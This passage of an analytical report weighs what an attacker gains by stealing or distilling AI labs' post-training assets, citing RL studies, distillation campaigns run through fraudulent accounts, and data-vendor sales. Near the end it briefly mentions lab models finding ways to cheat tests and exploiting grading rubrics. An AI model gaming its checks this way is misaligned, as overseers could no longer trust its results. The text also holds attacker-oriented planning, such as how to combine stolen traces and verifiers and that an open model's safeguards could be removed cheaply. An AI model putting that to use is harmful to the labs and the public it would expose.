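where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight attempts and two successes, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

In one experiment, the team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage solved.

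| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but the untrained model solved more of them than the trained one when both had 256 attempts. Training on a small set of stolen tasks also soon seems to yield little further improvement on new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones.

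The choice of algorithm made little difference. Models trained with six different algorithms all scored between 23.8% and 28.1% on new problems with one attempt. A thief who did not know which algorithm the lab used would probably lose little by guessing.

Larger Qwen models, a Llama model, and models trained on code or on problems with images showed much the same pattern. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

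Lucky guesses could explain part of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On AIME, the base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass every test.

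By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which was trained on traces of R1's solutions, solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. On this evidence, stolen traces can widen the range of problems a weak model can solve, while stolen verifiers mostly make it more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Yue and colleagues suggest that starting reinforcement learning from a model trained on a stronger model's traces may help for a time. An attacker who had stolen both traces and verifiers would naturally use them in that order.

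*ProRL* (2025) argues the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. The objection has some force against the experiment in the table, which stopped at 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained a Qwen model for more than 10,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks that usually runs from easier to harder. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it. The dispute in 2026 is therefore more about whether longer or better-organised runs overcome the limit than about what short, standard runs achieve.

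It is hard to settle whether training gives a model new abilities or amplifies old ones, partly because nobody can show that a base model is incapable of solving a problem. Even if it fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 1.2%. A training run that raises the rate from 1% to 80% might count as creating an ability or as amplifying one. The distinction matters little to an attacker who wants a working product, except on tasks where the attacker's model never succeeds, because a verifier alone can't teach it anything there.

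A thief with both traces and verifiers might be able to get around this. Suppose a task has ten steps and the thief's model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts include a success. If the thief supplies the first seven steps from a stolen solution, the model has only three left and succeeds 12.5% of the time, so 88% of groups include a success. The thief could then supply fewer steps as the model improves. This calculation assumes the model can follow the lab's seven steps well enough to continue from them, which a weak model might not be able to do.

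### Gains that a random reward also produces

Experimenters may credit a verifier with some improvement that it did little to cause. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was right. Random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models but not those of other model families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the Qwen2.5-Math models' gains as substantial even with random or incorrect signals.

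A model should learn nothing on average from a coin-flip reward. In a group of eight attempts, some get a higher reward than others, but wrong attempts are as likely to get it as right ones. So the improvement has to come from something the model already had, or from a side effect of the training procedure.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retests the effect with three false rewards. One is given at random half the time, another only for wrong answers, and the third for matching an incorrect majority-vote answer from the model itself. The paper attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the models had already been trained on the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also attributes the gains to memorised answers, which training makes the model more likely to use.

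*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation based on clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how concentrated the model's output is on its favoured answers. The paper argues that its own data was not contaminated, because none of its datasets appears among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That list can't fully rule out contamination, so both explanations remain possible.

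In either case, the starting score used to calculate the share of the gap recovered has to include any gain from a random reward, because the attacker could have had those points without stealing anything. The effect also weakens some of the evidence on verifiers, since much open research uses Qwen models. The Qwen model that tolerated reversed rewards may have been improving partly for reasons unrelated to the rewards, so the result from the Llama model, which collapsed, is the more cautious one to rely on. Memorised benchmark answers are a less likely explanation for GLM 4.6's gains on unseen tasks in the simulated support organisation, because they would be of little use in a newly built environment.

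### Traces that are too hard for the student

A weak base model limits the value of traces too. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) tested ten students from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that the small ones had trouble learning from strong reasoners. It compared long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. It also compared large and small teachers within three model families, such as Qwen models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters.

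One likely reason is that a strong model skips steps. In the example of computing a median, its trace might go straight from "the list has even length" to the right line of code. Fine-tuning on such traces trains a small model to make the same jump, even though it would need several intermediate sentences to get there reliably.

Small models still benefit from strong traces, but less than large ones do. Trained on the same examples, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6. An attacker limited to small models could have a mid-sized open model solve the stolen prompts again, then train on its simpler solutions. But the attacker would then be using only the lab's prompts and not its reasoning, which is the expensive part of the stolen file.

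Missing knowledge is harder to fix. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two explanations for why small reasoning models fail even with plenty of room to reason. They may be poor at noticing uncertainty and revising their work, or they may need information that more reasoning cannot recover. The researchers ran Qwen and Gemma models with up to 14 billion parameters on each problem 16 times, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and kept the problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

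The two explanations have different consequences for a theft. Traces can show a model how to check and revise its work, but the earlier result on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that they supply few of the facts it lacks. A thief could give the model a search tool, but that helps only with facts recorded where the tool can find them.

### The computing bill

Stealing a verifier does not pay for the attempts it has to judge. The best public evidence on what those attempts cost comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computing power grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added their results, gives the formula as

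r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the computing power used, r₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the score is halfway from r₀ to A, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

With invented values of r₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the score is 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase, to a million, adds less than four points. An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit with a small part of the compute that a lab might use to gain the last few points. Developers can also use the curve to predict the result of a long run from a short one, so the attacker could test a stolen set of tasks with little compute before committing to it.

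The ceiling depends on the base model. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger one, Scout, for 50,000. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to the survey, Scout matched and then surpassed the smaller model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Allowing longer answers and processing more of them at once also raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress.

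A weak base model also wastes more of the attacker's computing power. In the earlier example of a task too hard for the attacker's model, only 7.7% of its groups of attempts included a success. The attacker would have to generate about 13 groups to get one the model can learn from, while nearly all of the lab's groups are useful. Dropping the hardest tasks reduces the waste but also removes some of the most valuable training material.

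A company or a state could afford this much computing power. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 100,000-hour run would cost $200,000, and DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 would cost about $294,000. The two long runs account for at most 150,000 of the 400,000 GPU-hours in the study by Khatri and colleagues, and much of the rest went on comparing design choices. A thief can read the published recipe and skip many of those comparisons. Long agentic tasks cost far more per attempt than mathematics problems, so these figures understate what an attacker would need to spend on a coding agent.

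Pretraining takes far more computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million GPU-hours, or $140 million at the same rental price. That is an upper limit for those models, but it shows why a thief would build on someone else's base model. How much of a lab's advantage the thief gains then depends on how good that base model is.

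### Whether the base matters more in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements directly relevant to how an attacker's base model limits the use of stolen post-training assets. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques used to build AI systems are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. If so, the attacker's base model limits how much the stolen assets are worth.

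Pachocki measures models by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the same average as the fine-tuning loss but taken over text the model has not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

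These differences compound because they apply to every token. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token stretch of the test text about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as probable.

Pretraining loss has also been falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A thief whose base model is six months behind a lab's could therefore be at a much greater disadvantage than before. The difference in loss would be 0.011 at the old rate and 0.078 at the new one, which is almost as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

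There are several reasons to be cautious about that comparison. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how later models divide text into tokens. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, so the steep part of the curve may not last. OpenAI's loss also broke its trend while two broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

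The strongest evidence that post-training matters in its own right comes from models with nearly the same loss. Kaplan, replying to Pachocki for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's capability index.

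| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which has a better base model, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That probably overstates the effect of training, because heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. An attacker who reproduced o3's training would still need the computing power to generate its long answers.

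Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If so, stolen post-training assets would have been most valuable in those years, when a rival's base model could be about as good as OpenAI's. The best base models have since been improving again, so the assets would close a smaller share of the gap. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks pretraining, so reasoning traces may record less of what the strongest models do.

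Open-weight base models have also been improving, so an attacker would still have a capable model to train with the stolen assets. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. With perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on other text, which reduces one of the doubts about OpenAI's figures.

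About half of the recent progress in open models therefore came from something other than better base models. That half includes post-training data and graders, better algorithms, longer training runs and more reasoning per answer. An attacker could steal the data and graders and copy some of the algorithms from published papers, but would have to pay for the rest. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs' closed models. Those labs' base models may also be better than any in his sample, and nobody has published losses for open and closed models on the same text.

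Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They mean the leading labs' models, and an open model might not be good enough. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on limits to pretraining loss, and Kaplan warns that such limits would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic already has thousands of training environments. If the labs' base models stopped improving while open ones caught up, such environments would make up more of a lab's remaining lead and be more worth stealing.

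## What an attacker could get without breaking in

An attacker may not need to steal environments like these, because some of the companies that build them for American labs also sell to other customers. The attacker can also download a lot of post-training material for free and train on answers from a lab's finished model, so a theft is useful only for what it adds to these sources.

### What anyone can download

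Olmo 3, whose data and code are public, is the most complete free substitute for a lab's post-training files. Nvidia has published millions of example answers from the post-training of its Nemotron models. In 2025 the Chinese company Skywork released Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on about 26 million comparisons. For comparison, Tülu 3's preference data contains 271,000 prompts.

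On competition mathematics, an attacker could get most of a closed model's performance from open material. Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, and OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5, which it released a few months earlier. The test has 30 questions, so GPT-5 was ahead by about five. Part of that lead probably comes from a better base model and more computing power, which a stolen dataset wouldn't provide. Open work does unusually well in competition mathematics, though, because problems with answer keys are easy to find. There is probably much less free material for long tasks in realistic workplaces, where environments cost the most to build.

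An attacker can also start from a finished open-weight model, whose developer has already done the post-training. On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced a joint investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. In the foreword to the findings, the two committees' chairmen cite an American developer's test, which found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The chairmen add that the Zhipu model's safeguards could be removed with a few thousand dollars of computing.

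If that test is right, an attacker interested only in hacking could have gotten a similar ability for free by waiting five months. The value of a theft to such an attacker is therefore better measured by how many months it saves than by how much it raises benchmark scores.

The chairmen also argue that much of the progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, the free models already contain some of what a thief would take from closed labs. When a company trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes it, everyone who downloads the model benefits from that training.

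### Training on a lab's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained smaller models on R1's traces. A company can also distill a competitor's model through the competitor's paid service without breaking in, although the terms of service usually forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

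| Lab | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request data and signs in the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

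Querying on this scale is cheap. If Claude wrote an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, an invented figure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens, about six times as many as the dataset DeepSeek made from R1. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $390,000. Because an agent calls the model many times in one task, the exchanges would cover far fewer complete tasks, 260,000 if each task took 50 exchanges.

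The answers also stay current, whereas a stolen dataset is not updated after the theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at 150,000 exchanges, but it bears most directly on the value of stolen graders. Its prompts had Claude score answers against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's run on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 512 attempts per step for more than 10,000 steps. If Claude had scored every attempt, at one score per exchange, the campaign would have covered fewer than 300 of those steps. The scores would have been more useful for training or checking a cheaper grader.

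An attacker can ask Claude to grade whatever their own model has just written, which is an advantage over using a stolen preference dataset. This also reduces the value of stealing a lab's grader. If the lab's finished model applies a rubric well to anyone's answers, stealing the private grader gains the attacker only the extra judgement that came from its special training.

An attacker can query a model for tasks as well as answers. Anthropic describes prompts designed to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. The quality of such tasks is uncertain, because many of the model-written tests in the audit that Gupta and Joshi describe were defective.

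Reasoning traces are harder to get this way. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Because Claude already had the answer, its reconstruction probably left out the false starts that make raw traces worth more than summaries. Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign.

For long agentic tasks, however, querying Claude could be better than having a stolen file of traces. A lab that runs Claude in its own environment still has the environment afterwards, so it can give Claude a half-finished attempt by the lab's own model and record how Claude continues. The recording then covers a mistake that the lab's model makes, which a fixed set of someone else's traces may not.

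Something close to on-policy distillation may already have happened. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a later set of accusations, in which the labs' methods included feeding conversations between their own models and users into Claude. This is not full on-policy distillation, because a service that returns only text does not provide the teacher's probabilities.

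### How much distillation has contributed

Anthropic made the later accusations on 10 September 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ClawBeat, one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to operators connected with Alibaba. The larger figure may include the smaller one, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

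Some methods in the September accusations go well beyond breaking terms of service. ClawBeat lists stolen credit cards, illegally obtained access keys, and transcripts of users' conversations bought from resellers. The labs still wouldn't have needed to break into Anthropic's own systems.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies, in a joint advisory, of extracting capabilities from American models. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither Anthropic's figures nor the advisory measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

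Outside observers attribute Chinese labs' progress to different causes. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, believes that training environments bought from an American vendor played a major part in improving two Chinese models. Anthropic says that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but it competes with these labs and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to rate the effect highly. The effect can't be judged from the number of exchanges alone. Guha and colleagues found that training on Claude 3.7's answers produced a weaker student model than training on R1's answers to the same questions, so even a large volume of Claude's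 output may not be better training material than free traces.

China's commerce ministry called the official US accusations baseless in fact and in law, as the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported in September. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). If true, this shows how common distillation is, but not how much Chinese labs gained from Claude.

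Other critics object to the word "attack" more than to the facts. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used way to compress models and accuses Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it did. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

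A commentary republished by Huxiu as *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) makes the more careful objection that Anthropic put three different things under one label: breach of a commercial contract, fraud with fake accounts, and the silent forwarding of users' requests to a foreign company. The commentary describes the ethics of distillation as unsettled, but it also criticizes the Chinese founders, whom its title calls politically stupid. It says ByteDance had banned distillation because it had learned from TikTok how a business dispute can become a national security case.

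China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the forwarding of users' data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. An investigation doesn't establish that the labs forwarded the data, but it does suggest that the authorities in Beijing took at least part of Anthropic's account seriously.

These campaigns make it harder to choose A0 when calculating the share of the gap recovered. So far A0 has been the best score the attacker could reach lawfully, but someone prepared to steal files would presumably also open fake accounts. In the earlier invented example, the theft raised the score from a lawful 65 to 68, against 80 for the lab's model, recovering 20% of the gap. If the attacker could have reached 67 by querying the lab's model, the theft added only one of the remaining 13 points, or 8%. The lawful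 baseline is right for judging how much the attacker gained from misconduct of any kind, and the higher baseline for judging how much better protection of the files would have prevented.

A lab can also make queries less useful to an attacker over time, which it can't do with a dataset the attacker has already copied. Anthropic, for example, has built tools to detect prompts designed to draw out reasoning, shares information about offending accounts with other labs, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation.

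### Buying from the lab's suppliers

Forbes reported in 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), this second-hand estimate came from two entrepreneurs who said executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given it to them. It covers labelling services in general, with no separate figure for reinforcement learning environments.

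Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for high-end training data at 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or about $140 million to $290 million at seven yuan to the dollar. That is hard to reconcile with the $500 million estimate. The two figures could both be right if a good part of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling, but otherwise one of them is substantially wrong.

Even the higher estimate averages only $83 million per lab, whereas Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments alone in one year. The Chinese labs therefore buy from the same market as their American rivals, but on a much smaller scale.

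The best evidence about what the money buys comes from ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy. On 11 November it named nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, in connection with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes notes that the type of work and the strength of the evidence differed by company, so the list does not establish that all nine sold environments. The evidence about Mercor is more specific, because ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that the company had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

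SemiAnalysis believes that the vendor, Surge AI, sold environments to Moonshot, which used them to improve Kimi K2 Thinking, and to Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which used them to improve GLM-4.6. No public record confirms the sales. Such an improvement is at least plausible, since a single pass through one of Surge AI's environments raised GLM-4.6's score by 11 points in the published experiment described earlier.

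Mercor has published a similar result. It trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists, and the model's first-attempt success rate on 480 other tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report, the training tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has an incentive to show that they work. Still, a buyer with a few million dollars can apparently get the kind of gain a thief would hope for, along with instructions and technical support that a thief would lack.

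Purchase can save time too. Forbes reported that ready-made data may shorten the period that Chinese labs spend testing different ways of training.

American politicians have started to object to US data vendors working for Chinese labs. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), published in the New York Post on 30 August, reported on Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, four vendors with Chinese customers. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told the Post that companies working for Chinese labs should not receive US government contracts.

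Three months later, the two House committees included the claim about extracted capabilities in the third finding of their report, along with a claim that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Outsiders can't examine the classified briefings, and the advisories include the one from 8 September, so the finding should not count as independent confirmation of what the agencies had already alleged.

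None of the four vendors answered the New York Post. The head of Mercor later confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they account for less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes story. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary from People's Daily Online, reports that China provided about 2% of second-quarter revenue for one of the American vendors, which the article does not name at that point. A small share of a vendor's revenue can still be a large purchase for the customer, and it does not measure how useful the data was.

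Mercor seems to expect more of this business. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers, including Chinese model developers, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Mercor's critics in the industry are mostly its competitors. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two other data vendors, publicly attacked it over its Chinese sales. On 5 December, Scale's Fenkell (2026) wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that his company has long refused to sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. He welcomed the House committees' recommendation that Congress examine such sales. Scale is an interested party because it sells to the US military and would gain if Congress or the Pentagon shut its rivals out of that market.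 Its statement is therefore weak evidence about anyone else's conduct, though it is good evidence of Scale's own policy.

A ban on American sales would not end the supply, because China has its own vendors. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes one, UniPat, that was less than a year old and reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Chinese vendors charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete record of a piece of work done with software. These prices are similar to American ones, although a record of someone's work is not the same product as a task with tests.

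Quality is a serious problem in this market. Huxiu's November article describes orders passed through several layers of subcontractors, so that a 5-million-yuan order ends up paying only 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. In such an order, the first 5% may be carefully labelled and the rest filler. Chinese labs have responded by training models with and without each vendor's data and blacklisting vendors whose data doesn't help. An attacker who relies on purchases has to pay for these tests as well as the data. Data stolen from a leading lab's production runs would mostly have passed such tests already.

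### New data and a client's data

A vendor that sells new tasks to a Chinese lab is selling its own labour and expertise, and the American lab still has everything it had before. That is very different from handing over the tasks that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for, which gives the Chinese lab what an attacker would otherwise have to steal.

According to Kulikova's headline, Mercor is accused of selling China the data of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be the second case. The sales that ChinaTalk and Forbes describe, as summarised by EconoTimes, look more like the first, because they consist of labelling services, environments and standard datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers. On this evidence, the claim that Mercor passed on its clients' files remains an accusation, which its head denies.

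Some cases fall between the two. ChinaTalk notes that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Suppose an American lab pays a vendor for an imitation of an accounting program with 300 tasks. The vendor might later write 300 new tasks for the same imitation program and sell those to a Chinese lab. Whether it may do so depends on the contract. The Chinese lab would not receive the original tasks, but it would benefit from every bug the American lab had found.

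Staff who have spent a year writing tasks for one lab know which kinds of task it rejected and how strictly it wanted them graded, and they may apply that knowledge to the next order without copying anything. Fenkell makes a similar argument, that training data shows the priorities of the labs that commissioned it and where their models are heading. The argument suits his company's interests, but it is reasonable. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written after a data breach at Mercor, treats the stock of specialised expert data as an American advantage that is vanishing quickly.

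Exclusive contracts are the obvious protection against direct resale, but they cost so much more than ordinary ones that a lab is likely to use them only for the tasks it values most, which an attacker then can't buy.

### What only theft would supply

A leading lab does not sell its model's raw reasoning traces or show them to users in full. Traces from open models are public, which is the main reason stolen traces could lose their value so quickly, but open models are weaker. For problems that only the leading lab's model can solve, an attacker could get the complete reasoning only by stealing it.

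An attacker also can't get the lab's own reward model without breaking in, but has a fair substitute. Anyone who pays can have the finished model compare two answers. Its judgements reflect training against the reward model but don't reproduce the reward model's scores. Each query also costs money, while a stolen reward model runs on the thief's own machines and can label millions of answers without anyone noticing. The reward model may be the least valuable of the four assets to a thief who already has good public graders, unless the lab builds its reward model or verifier from a strong language model of its own.

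Private tests are harder to replace. Bought tasks come with tests, but every customer for a standard dataset gets the same ones. A lab's private tests include the fixes it made after its own models found ways to cheat. A lab also keeps some tests out of training to measure progress. A thief who trained on those could score well on them without gaining much ability, so they are more useful as a guide to the lab's priorities than as training material.

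Finally, a lab has records of what failed, such as training runs that collapsed, rubrics that its models learned to exploit, and vendors whose data made no difference. Published papers mostly describe what worked. The study by Khatri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such records could save. Apart from its two long runs, it used at least 250,000 GPU-hours, partly to compare design choices. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is at least $500,000 for one study of one part of post-training, and a large lab must run many such comparisons.

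An attacker can't get these records from queries or vendors, because a finished model contains no list of the experiments behind it and a vendor sees only its own part of the work. The records are closer to the know-how in RAND's report than to a dataset, and a thief could not train a model on them directly. A rival lab that already has computing power and a data budget would gain the most, because it would otherwise have to run many of the same failed experiments itself.

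## Where these assets are kept and how they have leaked

To get a lab's raw reasoning traces, reward model or private tests, an attacker has to copy them from the lab or its suppliers. These files are mostly small, many people and programs need to read them, and data vendors hold copies of some of them. Labs' published security measures focus on final weights, which are far larger and which few people need to read in full. Two of the best-known leaks of post-training material happened at vendors, Scale AI in 2025 and Mercor in 2026.

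### Where each asset usually sits

Leading closed labs do not disclose where they store each asset, how many copies exist, how many staff can read it, or what vendors must delete when a contract ends. The documentation for open training frameworks shows where the software loads these assets from. Closed labs' systems are probably similar, because they have to solve the same practical problems.

A large training job runs on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and each machine reads its share of the dataset. Developers therefore usually keep datasets in shared storage, either a cloud service or a networked disk. The documentation for verl, an open reinforcement learning framework that began at ByteDance, describes training data as ordinary files of rows. When a task has a checkable answer, the row holds the answer with the prompt. For the median function, the request and its tests would be in the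 same row, so a thief who copied the file would get both.

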